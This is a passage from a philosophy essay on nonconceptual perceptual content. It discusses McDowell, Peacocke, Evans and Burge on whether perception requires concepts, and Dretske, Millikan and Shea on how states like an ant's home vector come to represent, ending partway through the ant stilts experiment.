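3. So insofar as experience gives her reasons, its content is conceptual.

Heck explains that part of this argument's appeal is that, if experience has the same kind of content as belief, the woman can simply believe the content of her experience. But on this model, any part of her experience that she cannot conceptualise cannot help justify her beliefs. Evans had observed that people see far more shades of colour than they have concepts for. McDowell answered that a perceiver can form a concept of a shade on the spot by attending to it and thinking of it as "that shade".

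A critic could deny that experience gives reasons and say that it justifies beliefs only because it reliably causes true ones. Heck is reluctant to accept this. When he says that he believes his cup is yellow because of how it looks, he means to give his reason.

McDowell's requirement that reasons be conceptual is easier to doubt. In the earlier example, someone sees that two paint chips differ slightly in shade but has only the concept red for both. Her judgement that they differ is sensitive to how they look, since she would withdraw it if they came to look the same in better light. She can also reflect on whether the light is misleading her, which requires the concepts of a chip, of light and of difference, but not a concept of every shade she sees. McDowell could reply that a detail she cannot think about cannot be *her* reason, however systematically it affects her judgement. The disagreement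 is then about whether a reason must be something the thinker can consider as a reason. Heck and Peacocke think it need not be, but if it must, McDowell's conclusion follows fairly easily.

Jerry Fodor suspected that Heck's view confuses what justifies a claim with what justifies a person in making it. Heck replies that Fodor confuses two things himself, since it can seem to someone that a cup is yellow without her believing that it seems so. On Heck's view, her reason for judging that the cup is yellow is that it seems so to her, and she doesn't need a belief about her experience for it to support her judgement.

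Heck also argues that the requirement, even if true, does not settle which concepts a perceiver must have, because perception could have the same kind of content as belief without requiring the same concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bermúdez and Josefa Toribio doubt that this is possible. Bermúdez asks why belief would require concepts and perception would not, if their contents were of the same kind. Toribio argues that a correct description of what a creature perceives must be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world, which depends on its abilities.

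McDowell's argument applies only to states that give the subject reasons. Heck notes that a philosopher who considers all perceptual experience conceptual can still allow nonconceptual content in subpersonal states. The state that registers the offset in Julesz's patterns is not the perceiver's reason for anything. If we ask her why she thinks some of the dots are in front, she can only say that they look that way. To conclude that the offset state has no content, we would need a further argument that states inside a mechanism do not really represent anything.

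### Content inside a mechanism

McDowell gave such an argument in *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994), mainly a reply to Dennett. His example was "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", a 1959 study by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues that described nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. McDowell objected to taking the title literally. We can say that the *frog* sees a fly because the frog lives among flies and catches them. Its brain receives and sends signals but does not itself live among flies or deal with them. McDowell thought scientists could still describe parts of the brain as if they passed messages to one another, and might need to do so to explain how the frog sees. But he held that such explanations cover what makes perception possible, not what perception is.

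His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Only something that is in touch with an environment, as a frog is with flies, literally represents how things are around it.
2. A mechanism inside an animal is not itself in touch with an environment, because it only responds to some signals and produces others.
3. So content belongs literally to the animal, and to its internal mechanisms only in an "as if" sense.

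None of this requires the frog to reason. In *Mind and World*, McDowell also allowed that animals without concepts are perceptually sensitive to their surroundings, although he denied that they have the kind of experience that thinkers have. By the standard in the frog example, the cat can hear a sound on its left even if it cannot think about it. McDowell would deny only that a circuit in the cat's auditory system literally represents the sound's direction.

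John Searle argued for a stricter condition in *Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science* (1990). His "connection principle" holds that an unconscious state can have genuine content only if it could, in principle, become conscious. People represent things under particular aspects, so someone can want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O. Searle held that no facts about behaviour or the nervous system settle which aspect a person is representing. He also thought that a belief, while unconscious, exists only as a state of the nervous system. He concluded that an unconscious belief represents something under a particular aspect only because it can give rise to a conscious thought that does so. On this view, a sleeping person can believe that Paris is in France, but grammatical rules and stages of visual processing that could never become conscious have no genuine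 content. Describing them as having content is like saying that a plant turns its leaves because it wants sunlight.

The principle connects content with consciousness, so it would support a requirement about reasoning only if whatever can become conscious must also be available to reasoning. Searle also needs to explain why, if an unconscious belief gets its aspect from what it could cause, a grammatical state cannot get its aspect in the same way, since it can cause a speaker to judge consciously that a sentence is ungrammatical. He would answer that the judgement is about the sentence and not about the rule. But this assumes that only a conscious thought with the same content can settle what an unconscious state represents, which is close to what he needs to prove. Even if unconscious states cannot distinguish water from H₂O, they may have less fine-grained content, such as that something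 is on the left.

Most replies to the "as if" view appeal to scientific practice. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, observes that vision scientists routinely ascribe information about probabilities and retinal disparity to perceivers who could not state it. She adds that a theory of the mind's subsystems is psychological, and more than a description of physical mechanisms, because it ascribes content to them. Linguists do something similar. Skidelsky mentions Noam Chomsky's comparison of two sentences, "He thinks Bill is a nice guy" and "The woman he married thinks Bill is a nice guy". English speakers can take "he" to refer to Bill in the second sentence but not the first, and few could say why. Chomsky argued that the best explanation of such facts involves unconscious states that carry information about how pronouns can refer.

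Tyler Burge made a more specific argument from vision science in *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), decades before his general theory of perceptual representation. David Marr's theory describes how the visual system works out the shapes and positions of objects from patterns of light. Burge argued that it identifies states in the visual system partly by what they represent in the environment, such as edges and surfaces, and relies on these contents to explain how people usually see correctly and sometimes do not. Julesz's experiments show why this can be useful. One state in the visual system correctly registers that a section of dots is offset. A later state wrongly represents that section as being at a different depth, when both patterns are flat. Ascribing content to both states lets us say at which stage the error arose.

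Frances Egan challenged Burge's interpretation in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (1992). She argued that a computational theory identifies a mechanism's states by the mathematical function the mechanism computes. On her view, what the states represent is not part of the theory proper, though describing it helps to show how a mathematical process enables an animal to see in its normal surroundings. A device that compared two arrays of dots could perform the same calculation in an environment where the offset between them had nothing to do with depth. If Egan is right, vision scientists can constantly talk about content without their theories requiring the mechanisms to have it literally. So usage alone cannot settle the matter, since McDowell accepted the usage too.

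Bermúdez therefore could not rely on usage alone when he defended subpersonal content in *Nonconceptual content: From Perceptual Experience to Subpersonal Computational States* (1995). He proposed general conditions for a state to represent something, including that it can misrepresent. The conditions do not mention concepts, and he argued that some states in information-processing systems meet them. Those who regard such content as merely "as if" have to say which requirement these states fail. If they answer that only a reasoning subject's states have literal content, they assume the link between content and reasoning that they need to establish. They would also have to deny literal content to the frog's states as well as to those of its brain.

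McDowell's own answer, that only a whole animal is in touch with an environment, avoids this problem. But we literally ascribe functions to an animal's parts, even though those functions usually depend on the life of the whole animal. A heart's function is to pump blood because of what this does for the animal, but the heart does the pumping. Similarly, a state in the visual system could represent an edge because of how it helps the animal see and act, even though only the animal sees the edge.

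## How does Peacocke reject the requirement?

Christopher Peacocke defends contents that belong to the conscious experience of a whole perceiver, so the doubts about content inside mechanisms do not apply to them. If he is right, a cat might see a surface in front of it in the same sense as a person does, although it cannot reason about what it sees. Evans denied this, at least for a cat with no concepts. Peacocke himself once argued, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), that a creature needs at least one concept, that of itself, before any of its states can have spatial content. He was stricter than Evans on that point, and he took about ten years to change his mind.

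### Filling in the space around a perceiver

*A Study of Concepts* also gives a detailed theory of nonconceptual content. Suppose a woman is looking across a room. To specify what her experience represents, Peacocke starts with an origin in her body and axes that run from it, such as left to right and front to back. For each point that she can just tell apart from its neighbours, he then states whether there is a surface there and, if so, which way it faces, how solid it is, and its hue, brightness and saturation. Many ways of filling the space around her fit this description, because her eyes do not register every difference. Together, these ways make up the content of her experience, which Peacocke calls scenario content. The experience is correct if one of them matches the actual space around her.

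The woman does not need the concepts of an axis or of saturation, which only the theorist uses. She sees the far wall as being at a definite distance, but not as a certain number of feet or metres away. A description in words tends to miss this, but the theory captures it because a scenario includes the distance itself and no unit.

Scenario content doesn't capture every difference between experiences. In an example that goes back to Ernst Mach, people can see a square standing on one corner as either a tilted square or an upright diamond. The two experiences differ, but their scenario content is the same because the surfaces are in the same places. Peacocke therefore added a second layer, made up of objects, properties and relations, which he called protopropositional content. Someone who sees the figure as a square sees its symmetry about the lines through the midpoints of opposite sides,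 while someone who sees it as a diamond sees its symmetry about the lines through opposite corners, and neither needs the concept of symmetry.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler explanation by Michael Tye. He suggests that the experience represents the figure as square in both cases, but as tilted in one and upright in the other. Neither explanation uses the perceiver's concepts.

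We can say what the space around a cat would have to be like for the cat's experience to be correct, just as we can for the woman. So it is surprising that Peacocke denied the autonomy thesis, the claim that a creature with no concepts can be in states with nonconceptual content. Bermúdez and Macpherson point out that nonconceptual content can explain the behaviour of creatures without concepts only if that thesis is true.

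### Does a map need an "I"?

Peacocke's reason for denying it had to do with what it takes for a state to represent space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, which we can set out in steps:

1. A creature's states have genuine spatial content only if the creature grasps its surroundings in a minimally objective way.
2. To do that, it must be able to use these states to build and update an integrated map of its surroundings, and to recognise a place as one it has met before.
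3. This requires it to represent both how places are arranged and how its own position among them changes.
4. A creature can represent its own changing position only if it has at least a rudimentary first-person concept.
5. So a creature with no concepts has no states with genuine spatial content.

Suppose a cat leaves the garden by a gate and later returns to the gate from the other side. If it only has a fixed response to each view, it doesn't connect the two. To treat them as views of one place, it must somehow allow for its own movement. Peacocke concluded that conceptual and nonconceptual content "must be elucidated simultaneously", since neither is fully intelligible without the other.

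Evans sets a much weaker condition for spatial content. A rat meets it by swimming towards a sound, because the sound affects where the rat goes in a useful way. On Peacocke's argument, the rat would also have to keep track of places and of itself among them, which would require a concept. The argument therefore makes content itself, not just conscious experience, depend on having a concept.

Bermúdez replied in *Peacocke's Argument against the Autonomy of Nonconceptual Content* (1994). He kept the connection between the map and the creature's own position but rejected step 4, because he thought a creature could have both abilities without a first-person concept. In later work he developed this into the notion of a nonconceptual point of view. Perception carries a good deal of information about the perceiver. As someone walks towards a door, its outline grows in her visual field at a rate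 that depends on how fast she walks. She can also feel the position of her limbs without looking. An animal could use information of this sort to keep track of its place on a map without thinking about itself.

This is convincing if the Generality Constraint sets the standard for concepts, as Peacocke held in 1992. A creature with a first-person concept could combine it with its other concepts and so think that it was hungry or that it used to be smaller. But an animal that keeps track of its position may use the result only to find its way. The map may not include anything that stands for the animal. If the map always gives the nest's distance and direction from the animal, it fixes the animal's position without marking it. Kristina Musholt similarly thinks that perception and bodily awareness supply information about the self without any component that refers to it.

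According to *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, Bermúdez also argued that denying the autonomy thesis rules out at least one explanation of how conceptual content develops. If infants have no nonconceptual contents until they have a concept, such contents cannot help explain how they acquire their first concept. The thesis could still be false, because the first concept might be innate or arise in some other way.

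In *Non‐conceptual Content*, published in the same journal, Peacocke (1994) replied to Bermúdez and kept to his own view. He gave it up in a 2002 postscript, written for a collection edited by York Gunther, where he agreed that a creature can map its surroundings and keep track of its own position without a first-person concept. Coates, reviewing the collection in *Essays on Nonconceptual Content*, describes how Peacocke separated spatial content from judgement. Peacocke now held that a state can represent objective space even if it never leads to a full judgement, which would involve being able to reflect on one's grounds.

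In 2014 Peacocke went further and described a "nonconceptual parent" of the first-person concept. A subject has this parent when its states represent the subject as standing in spatial relations to other things. So even if a map needs an element that stands for the creature itself, that element need not be a concept.

Peacocke rejected the reasoning requirement by coming to accept the autonomy thesis and holding that creatures without concepts can have conscious experiences. The autonomy thesis alone was not enough, since Evans accepted it too and still held the requirement.

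### Learning what a pyramid is

Peacocke gave his fullest defence of nonconceptual content in conscious experience shortly before the postscript, in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* (2001). There he counts two concepts as different if someone could rationally make a judgement with one without making the corresponding judgement with the other. A person can judge that a floor plan is square without judging that it is a regular diamond, so these are different concepts of the same shape. He does not assume that having concepts requires language, or even that concepts satisfy the Generality Constraint, and leaves it to others to argue for these conditions.

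In the paper, Peacocke argues against conceptualists such as McDowell and Bill Brewer, who hold that experience has only conceptual content. One of his arguments is about learning, and he uses the example of a teacher who shows a girl some pyramids to teach her the concept of a pyramid.

1. The concept is observational, so seeing a pyramid must be enough to make it rational for her to apply it, provided she takes her experience at face value.
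2. Her experience during the lesson must therefore represent the object in front of her as having the shape of a pyramid.
3. The content of that experience cannot include the concept of a pyramid, or she would have needed the concept before the lesson.
4. So her experience represents the shape without using that concept.

This shows that she can see the shape without the concept of a pyramid, but not that she could see it with no concepts at all. A conceptualist can say that she sees the object as having *that shape*, and then learns to call things with that shape pyramids. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adina Roskies takes the argument further, holding that if nonconceptual perception plays no essential part in such learning, we are left with an unacceptable form of nativism, the view that the concepts are innate.

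Peacocke also rejects the suggestion about "that shape", because the phrase includes the general concept of shape, and it is implausible that anyone needs this concept just to see things as having particular shapes. The conceptualist might drop the general concept and keep a bare "that". Peacocke agrees that people have such thoughts. Someone who has never come across the concept of timbre may hear a clarinet and think "that's beautiful" about its timbre. But his thought is about the timbre rather than, say, the pitch because of the way he hears the sound, so we can't use the thought to explain what that way of hearing is.

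Brewer replies that an experience of a shade consists in having a content that includes the concept "that shade". If so, neither the experience nor the concept has to come first, and the charge of circularity fails. But Peacocke also imagines two people who see a figure in exactly the same way, although one thinks of it as "that rectangle" and the other as "that straight-sided figure". Brewer would have to find another demonstrative concept that both of them have, and give a reason to think they have it, other than that his theory requires it.

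McDowell preferred to say that the perceiver has a recognitional concept of the shade, based on a possibly short-lived ability to recognise it again. Peacocke objects, citing Diana Raffman's observation that people can tell apart many more shades than they can remember or identify. He adds that nobody can recognise a shade on first seeing it, yet the first experience of it is as specific as any later one. Asking the person to match samples that are all in view could show how specific the experience is without relying on memory.

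### From seeing to judging

If the girl's experience has nonconceptual content, Peacocke still has to explain how it can make her judgement rational, since McDowell argued that only conceptual contents can justify a belief. He answers that part of having an observational concept is being ready to apply it when things look a certain way. Someone who has the concept of a square is willing to judge "that's a square" when her experience presents a figure as symmetrical about the bisectors of its sides and she takes the experience at face value. When she sees it as symmetrical about the bisectors of its angles, the experience makes it rational to judge that it is a regular diamond, but not, by itself, that it is a square, even though every regular diamond is a square.

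Peacocke thinks that only conceptual contents can stand in inferential relations, so he does not regard the step from experiencing an object's shape to believing that it is square as an inference. The step is still more than a causal process that happens to produce true beliefs, because a philosopher can explain why it leads to the truth. The experience is correct only if the object has a certain shape, and anything with that shape is square. The perceiver need not know this explanation, just as people are right to conclude from "it is cold and it is wet" that it is wet, even if they could not explain the logic of "and".

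The comparison with logic is imperfect because someone who reasons about the weather can think both the premise and the conclusion, whereas the perceiver can think only the conclusion. Peacocke can reply that the way the figure looks is part of what her experience is like for her, so she has something to base her conclusion on even if she cannot judge it. This reply depends on the experience being conscious. A hidden state in her visual system might have the same correctness condition and lead just as reliably to the same judgement, but she would have no idea why she was making it.

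According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arnon Cahen finds a tension in this combination of views. Scenario content consists of ways the space around a perceiver might be filled, while a reason is supposed to be something she has from her own point of view. Peacocke therefore has to describe correctly what her experience represents and also explain how she grasps it.

### "It looks that way"

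McDowell objected in *Mind and World* that Peacocke separates the reasons for which a person believes something from the reasons she can give. He argued that whatever she can put into words must be conceptual, so if she must be able to state her reasons, an experience can be one of them only if its content is conceptual.

Byrne (1996), in *Spin Control*, grants for the sake of argument that people must be able to state their reasons, at least minimally, and shows that McDowell's conclusion still does not follow. If we ask a woman why she thinks an object is square, she can say "Because it looks square". She needs the concept of a square to say this, and the belief she expresses has conceptual content. But that belief is about her experience, and the experience itself may not involve the concept. McDowell could point out that the experience cannot be her reason for judging that the object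 is square unless she has the concept. Byrne answers that she needs the concept to make that judgement at all, so we can infer nothing from her having it about what her experience requires.

Peacocke is not convinced that a thinker must be able to state her reasons, but he thinks his view can meet that demand. The woman can say "I believe it's square because it looks that way". Her phrase "that way" expresses a concept, but it refers to a nonconceptual way of seeing a shape. She can also examine her reason, as McDowell thinks any rational thinker must be able to, by asking whether something's looking that way is a good reason to judge that it is square.

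McDowell, by contrast, thinks that "that way" expresses a way things can look rather than referring to one, which lets him put the concept into the content of the experience. Tappenden (2007), in *Perceptual Experiences, Concepts and the Reasons Behind our Beliefs*, argues that Peacocke and McDowell have different theories of concepts and that their dispute about articulability rests on an equivocation. "Giving a reason" can certainly mean either picking the reason out or stating all of its content. The woman has picked out her reason, which is enough for her to examine it. If McDowell requires her to state its full content, he needs an argument that does not just appeal to her ability to reflect.

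Brewer objected in *Perception and Reason* (1999) that a thinker must be able to recognise her reasons *as* reasons. He thought that someone with nonconceptual experiences could do so only indirectly. She would have to notice that she was in a certain kind of state, add that states of this kind are reasons to believe that something is square, and conclude that she had such a reason. Peacocke agrees that this would be unacceptable, but on his account neither the content of her experience nor that of her judgement is about her own mind. Her experience presents an object as having a shape, given in a certain way, and she moves from there to the judgement that the object is square.

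To see that this is a good step, she needs a concept of the way the object looks, which she can form because she is having the experience. She must also be sensitive to which ways of looking support the concept of a square. She can check a given way by asking whether she would have reason to think something was square if it looked that way, and she can answer using her ordinary ability to judge shapes by sight.

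Brewer objected in 2005 that proposals like this one do not explain how the subject appreciates her reason without falling back on foundationalism, the view that beliefs ultimately rest on something that needs no support from other beliefs. He thought that conceptualists can explain this more easily, because anyone whose experience has conceptual content already grasps how that content bears on other contents. Conceptualism does make the explanation easier, but it also requires a creature to understand something about reasons before it can have the experience at all. Those who think that babies see much as adults do will find this requirement unacceptable.

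Heck agrees with Peacocke that nonconceptual experiences can justify beliefs, but he questions the idea that we bring them into thought by thinking about them. He says this reminds him of sense-datum theories, on which people are directly aware of inner objects and only indirectly aware of things like cups. That would be a good objection if the woman had to think about how the object looked before she could work out its shape. On Peacocke's account, she can simply judge that it is square, and she thinks about how it looks only if she reflects on her judgement.

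The reply about "that way" does not help with a creature that cannot think demonstratively about how things look, as a cat presumably cannot. If a state can be a subject's reason only when the subject could single it out in thought, the cat's perceptual states are not its reasons. Dropping this condition and relying on Peacocke's account of the step from experience to judgement does not help either, because a creature with no concepts makes no judgements. If the cat turns its head for a reason, we need another way to explain this, such as Susan Hurley's account of animals' reasons.

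A young child may be able to judge correctly that a tile is square long before she can think about how the tile looks to her. Peacocke says that people do not need such reflection to make perceptual judgements, so he can hold that the child's experience already makes her judgement rational. McDowell and Brewer would have to say either that she has no reason for her judgement or that she can reflect more than she appears to. It seems better to say that she has a reason but cannot yet cite it to defend her judgement. Even if McDowell and Brewer were right about reasons, the child's experience and the cat's could still be correct or incorrect.

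### What animals share with us

Peacocke comes closest to contradicting Evans when he discusses animals. He defends what he calls the soft line, that nonlinguistic animals with few or no concepts can have some of the conscious perceptual states with representational content that adult humans have. The hard line is that they can have none of them. Peacocke takes the soft line because he finds it very hard to accept that an animal could never have an experience of a surface at a certain distance and angle in exactly the sense that a person does. He adds that the brain structures involved in perception in the higher species are similar in significant respects to ours.

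By then Peacocke had come to think that the comparison with animals and infants was the most important reason for believing in nonconceptual content. In another 2001 paper, which Tappenden quotes, he wrote that an animal's experience and a person's can have "literally the same representational property", even if the person's experience also represents many other things.

McDowell holds strictly to the requirement, but he credits animals with what he calls proto-subjectivity, an analogue of human subjectivity, and does not think of them as automata.

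Evans could admit that a cat's state and a woman's have the same content, and still say that only the woman's is a conscious experience. He had already accepted that conscious experience can have nonconceptual content, so Peacocke's arguments against McDowell and Brewer do not count against him. Only the premise that the cat's state is also conscious does, and Peacocke supports it by appealing to intuition and to the similarity between cat and human brains. Evans also relied on intuition when he said that a subject of experience must have thoughts. The similarity between brains gives Peacocke some advantage, but not a decisive one, because he does not show that the structures we share with cats are enough for consciousness.

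Peacocke's soft line, as he formulates it, is also compatible with Evans's requirement, because it is about animals with no concepts *or with only minimal ones*. If every animal that shares our experiences had a few simple concepts and used them to plan what to do, the soft line would be true and each of these animals could still satisfy the reasoning requirement. Peacocke contradicts Evans only if the soft line also holds for animals with no concepts. In 1992 he could not have said this about experiences of surfaces and distances, because he did not think such animals could have spatial content. He could say it after he accepted the autonomy thesis.

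### What his denial leaves open

Peacocke writes that he is discussing conscious, personal-level contents. His arguments therefore do not apply to a state in the auditory system of a cat that is half asleep and unaware of any sound, or to a speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scenario content would not suit such knowledge anyway, since grammatical rules have nothing to do with how surfaces fill the space around someone.

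Peacocke also does not argue that nonconceptual content helps to explain features of what people do intentionally, although he would expect a defender of such content to claim this. Psychologists disagreed about whether the content of experience, or of the states that precede it, controls a movement while it is happening or affects action only through memory, and he did not want to go into their evidence. He also thought the case for nonconceptual content did not depend on any particular view about action.

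Conscious experiences and the states that steer movement could still have different contents. Coates reports that Andy Clark argued for a distinction between the two, and that Clark's action-guiding contents are apparently not conscious. The state that directs Evans's rat towards a sound might then have content without being the sort of state Peacocke's paper is about.

Peacocke agrees with McDowell that a creature cannot conceive of the world as objective just by having experiences with nonconceptual content. The cat's experience is correct or incorrect depending on how things objectively are, but the cat may have no idea that things are a certain way whether or not it can find out. Peacocke explains what the cat lacks by distinguishing *exhaustive* grounds from merely *canonical* ones.

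Suppose an animal sees that three posts are in a straight line. It may remember this, and it may change its mind if it walks round the posts and they do not look as they should from the other side. If looking, remembering and using its map are the only ways it could come to accept or reject this content, these grounds are exhaustive for it, and it does not have the concept of a straight line. A child who cannot tell by looking may lay a ruler along the posts. Seeing that things are in line still has a special role in her concept, which makes it a canonical ground, but she also accepts other evidence that the same relation holds, and there is no limit in principle to what this evidence might be.

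Peacocke applies the same test to thoughts about oneself. A creature might learn about itself only through perception, memory and its map. It could register that it is under a tree or that there is a wood behind it, but it would have no conception of what it would be to have rolled over four times in its sleep. This creature has an integrated map of its surroundings, as Peacocke's 1992 argument required, but it lacks a full conception of itself. With this example, Peacocke moves part of the way towards his later view that a map does not need a first-person concept.

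He conjectures that this difference is the deeper reason why perceptual content cannot be conceptual. If we described all of an animal's experience in terms of concepts, we would credit it with a grasp of objectivity that it does not have. An animal that can only look clearly differs from a child who reaches for a ruler, but other cases are less clear. A chimpanzee that pokes a branch with a stick to find out whether the branch will hold has done more than look, but one such test hardly shows that it would accept any evidence that bore on the question. Openness to new kinds of evidence seems to come in degrees, much as inferential reach does. Peacocke can admit this without returning to Evans's requirement, because a creature may experience a branch as being in front of it whether or not it can think of the branch as existing independently of its experience.

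## If reasoning does not fix content, what does?

Peacocke's scenarios specify what an experience represents, but not how a state of a nervous system comes to represent anything. Evans began to explain this when he said that auditory input has spatial content for a rat because it affects where the rat swims, to the rat's advantage. Several philosophers have since worked out fuller accounts on which a state can have content without providing input to reasoning. These accounts differ on which states qualify, and an ant that misses its nest is a good case for comparing them.

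Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* can wander more than 100 m in search of food and then run straight back to the nest. They do this by path integration. As an ant walks, it tracks how far it goes and in which direction. It gets the direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. It combines the distances and directions into a running total, the home vector, which gives the distance and direction back to where it started.

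Suppose an ant walks 3 m east and then 4 m north from its nest. The nest is then 3 m west and 4 m south of the ant, so its home vector is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m long. Before the ant heads home, an experimenter carries it 2 m further east. The nest is now 5 m west and 4 m south, about 6.4 m away, but the ant cannot detect the move. It follows its original 5 m vector and ends up 2 m east of the nest.

Biologists readily describe such a case as an error about where the nest is. For instance, *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* contrasts the nest's actual position with its position "as computed by the ant's path integrator". This description does not settle whether any state of the ant was literally incorrect, because the ant's legs, compass and running total all worked normally.

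### Indicators that learning recruits

Fred Dretske began *Explaining Behavior* (1988) with states that are natural signs of something else. In his terms, an internal state C indicates a condition F if, given certain background conditions, C occurs only when F holds. Indication alone is not content, because it cannot be wrong. If F does not hold, C does not indicate it. But C can acquire the *function* of indicating F, and error is then possible because C can fail to perform that function.

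Dretske thought that learning could give C this function. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains the idea with an animal that learns to reach to the right for a peanut when a light comes on. Calling the reaching movement M, we can set out the process in four steps:

1. C occurs in the animal's brain when the light is on, and the light comes on when there is a peanut on the right. So C indicates F, that there is a peanut on the right.
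2. The animal happens to reach to the right when C occurs, and gets the peanut.
3. This reward strengthens the link between C and M, until C regularly causes M.
4. C now causes M because C indicated F. It has acquired the function of indicating F, so it represents that there is a peanut on the right, and it does so incorrectly if the light comes on when there is no peanut.

The last step relies on the distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which Dretske (2004) illustrates with a computer in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect. In the animal, C triggers the reach. The fact that C indicated peanuts is a structuring cause because it explains why C triggers a reach rather than some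 other movement. Dretske could therefore accept that biological events cause every movement and still hold that content helps to explain behaviour.

The home vector fits this account badly, because ants seem to inherit the ability to run home rather than learn it through rewards. According to Shea, Dretske accepted that natural selection can give a state the function of indicating something, so he could say that the ant's state misrepresented where the nest was. But he denied that such content explains behaviour, because what inherited states indicate "is (and was) irrelevant to what movements they produce". On this view, the ant ended up in the wrong place, but its misrepresentation of the nest's position does not explain where it ended up.

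### What the users of a state need

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory bases a state's content on what happens after the state occurs. It applies where one system produces a state and another, the consumer, uses it to guide behaviour. Shea illustrates it with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 m towards the sun. Responding this way helped earlier bees survive and reproduce when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance represents that there is nectar 400 m away towards the sun.

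In general, a state's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the way that explains why natural selection preserved that response. The explanation leaves out whatever is not specific to the response, such as the constant strength of gravity. The successes can be rare. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though hardly any do, and an alarm call could represent a predator even if most such calls were false.

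The consumer of the home vector is whatever steers the ant home. Running 3 m west and 4 m south takes an ant to its nest only if the nest is 3 m west and 4 m south of it, so the state's correctness condition is that the nest is there. When the experimenter puts the ant down, the nest is 5 m west and 4 m south, so the state is wrong by 2 m. For Millikan the state also has directive content, an instruction to run 3 m west and 4 m south, which the ant carries out perfectly. The state can have content even if no earlier ant had exactly this home vector, because selection favoured a general rule that relates vectors to places.

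Shea thinks the theory works well for signals between animals but is hard to apply inside a brain. Many states combine to produce a movement, and the connections between brain areas run forwards, backwards and sideways, so it is often unclear which part is the consumer. The ant's steering system may be simple enough to avoid this problem, but much of human vision is not.

### Perception and constancy

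Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), denies that biological function can explain what it is for a state to be accurate. Selection favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, and accuracy does not always help. A nervous animal that often sees predators where there are none may live longer than one that sees correctly. Millikan can reply that the nervous animal's state is still about predators, because it helped the animal's ancestors survive when a predator was present. That answers the example, but Burge's more general point is that accuracy and usefulness are different kinds of success, and that psychology explains perception in terms of accuracy.

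Burge thinks representation begins with perceptual constancies, capacities to perceive something as the same even though its effects on the senses vary. A sheet of grey paper sends much more light to the eye in sunshine than in shade, but it looks much the same grey in both. Vision scientists explain this by describing how the visual system forms a state that represents the paper's colour, correctly or incorrectly, from light that many combinations of colour and illumination could have produced. Burge contrasts perception with mere sensory registration, in which a state correlates with some condition and the animal benefits from the correlation. He thinks we can explain registration fully without saying that the state is correct or incorrect.

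Constancies do not require concepts or reasoning. Burge accuses philosophers who ask for more of over-intellectualising perception. According to the review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his main targets include Strawson, Evans, W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. He calls the view he opposes Individual Representationalism. As *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* explains, it holds that individuals can represent the objective world only if they also represent the conditions that such representation depends on. For example, someone might argue that a perceiver cannot see a stone as a solid object unless she has some idea that stones go on existing when nobody sees them. Burge answers that her visual system has to meet the conditions for representing stones, but she does not have to represent those conditions.

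Burge's account is a good answer to Strawson, but it affects only part of Evans's view, because Evans did not make content itself depend on thought. It undermines Evans's claim that the information belongs to the perceiver only if she can think. If a spider's visual system has constancies that guide how the whole spider hunts, there seems to be no reason to say that only its brain has the information.

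The home vector is a hard case for Burge because it is not a perception. The ant does not see or smell the nest while it runs, and on a strict reading of Burge's account, its running total only registers its past movements. On that reading, the experimenter separated the ant from its nest without making any of its states incorrect. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar problem about a spider that loses sight of its prey while stalking it. We want to say that the spider still represents where the prey is, and Schwarz complains that Burge is too intellectualist about everything except perception.

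The ant may also have something like a constancy. It measures distance accurately with or without a load and at different speeds, even though its strides lengthen as it runs faster. A defender of Burge could say that a true constancy must concern something the animal perceives around it, not its own movements. But then only the restriction to perception excludes the ant, and Burge needs another reason to think that only perception and states that depend on it can be correct or incorrect.

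### Relations that a system exploits

Shea keeps Millikan's idea that content depends on past success, but he does not require a consumer. His account has two parts. First, the system must have what he calls a task function, an outcome that it produces *robustly* and that some process has *stabilised*. An animal produces an outcome robustly if it does so across a range of inputs and external conditions. The outcome is stabilised if producing it in the past helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce, led the animal to learn to produce it, or kept the animal alive.

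The second part concerns how the system achieves the outcome. The system must have internal states that stand in useful relations to its surroundings, and process them in a way that uses those relations. One such relation is correlation. A state F carries information about a condition G if the probability of G is higher or lower when F occurs (P(G | F) ≠ P(G)). Shea calls this information exploitable if the difference holds for a single reason throughout some region, so that an animal can rely on it in new cases.

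Any state correlates with many conditions, so Shea needs a way to choose among them. He holds that a state represents the condition whose correlation with it gives an *unmediated* explanation of how the system performs its task. The home vector correlates with the number of strides the ant has taken, but this explains how the ant gets home only if we add that its strides correlate with distance and so with the position of the nest. The correlation with the nest's position explains the ant's return directly. The state therefore represents that the nest is 3 m west and 4 m south, and after the move it is wrong by 2 m, as it is on Millikan's account.

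As a practical test, Shea suggests asking which correlation would most improve the animal's chances of success if it were stronger. Counting strides more accurately would help an ant a little, but would not help one that an experimenter has carried 2 m east. A closer correlation between the home vector and the nest's position would help in both cases.

### Ants on stilts

Experiments on real ants can separate contents that normally go together. In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) tested whether *Cataglyphis* ants measure distance by keeping a kind of count of their strides. In the Tunisian desert, they trained ants to walk 10 m along a narrow channel from the nest to a feeder. They caught ants at the feeder, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, shortened the legs of others, and left a control group unaltered. Then they put each ant, with a piece of food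 to carry home, into a parallel channel 24 m long and noted where it stopped running and began to search back and forth for the nest.

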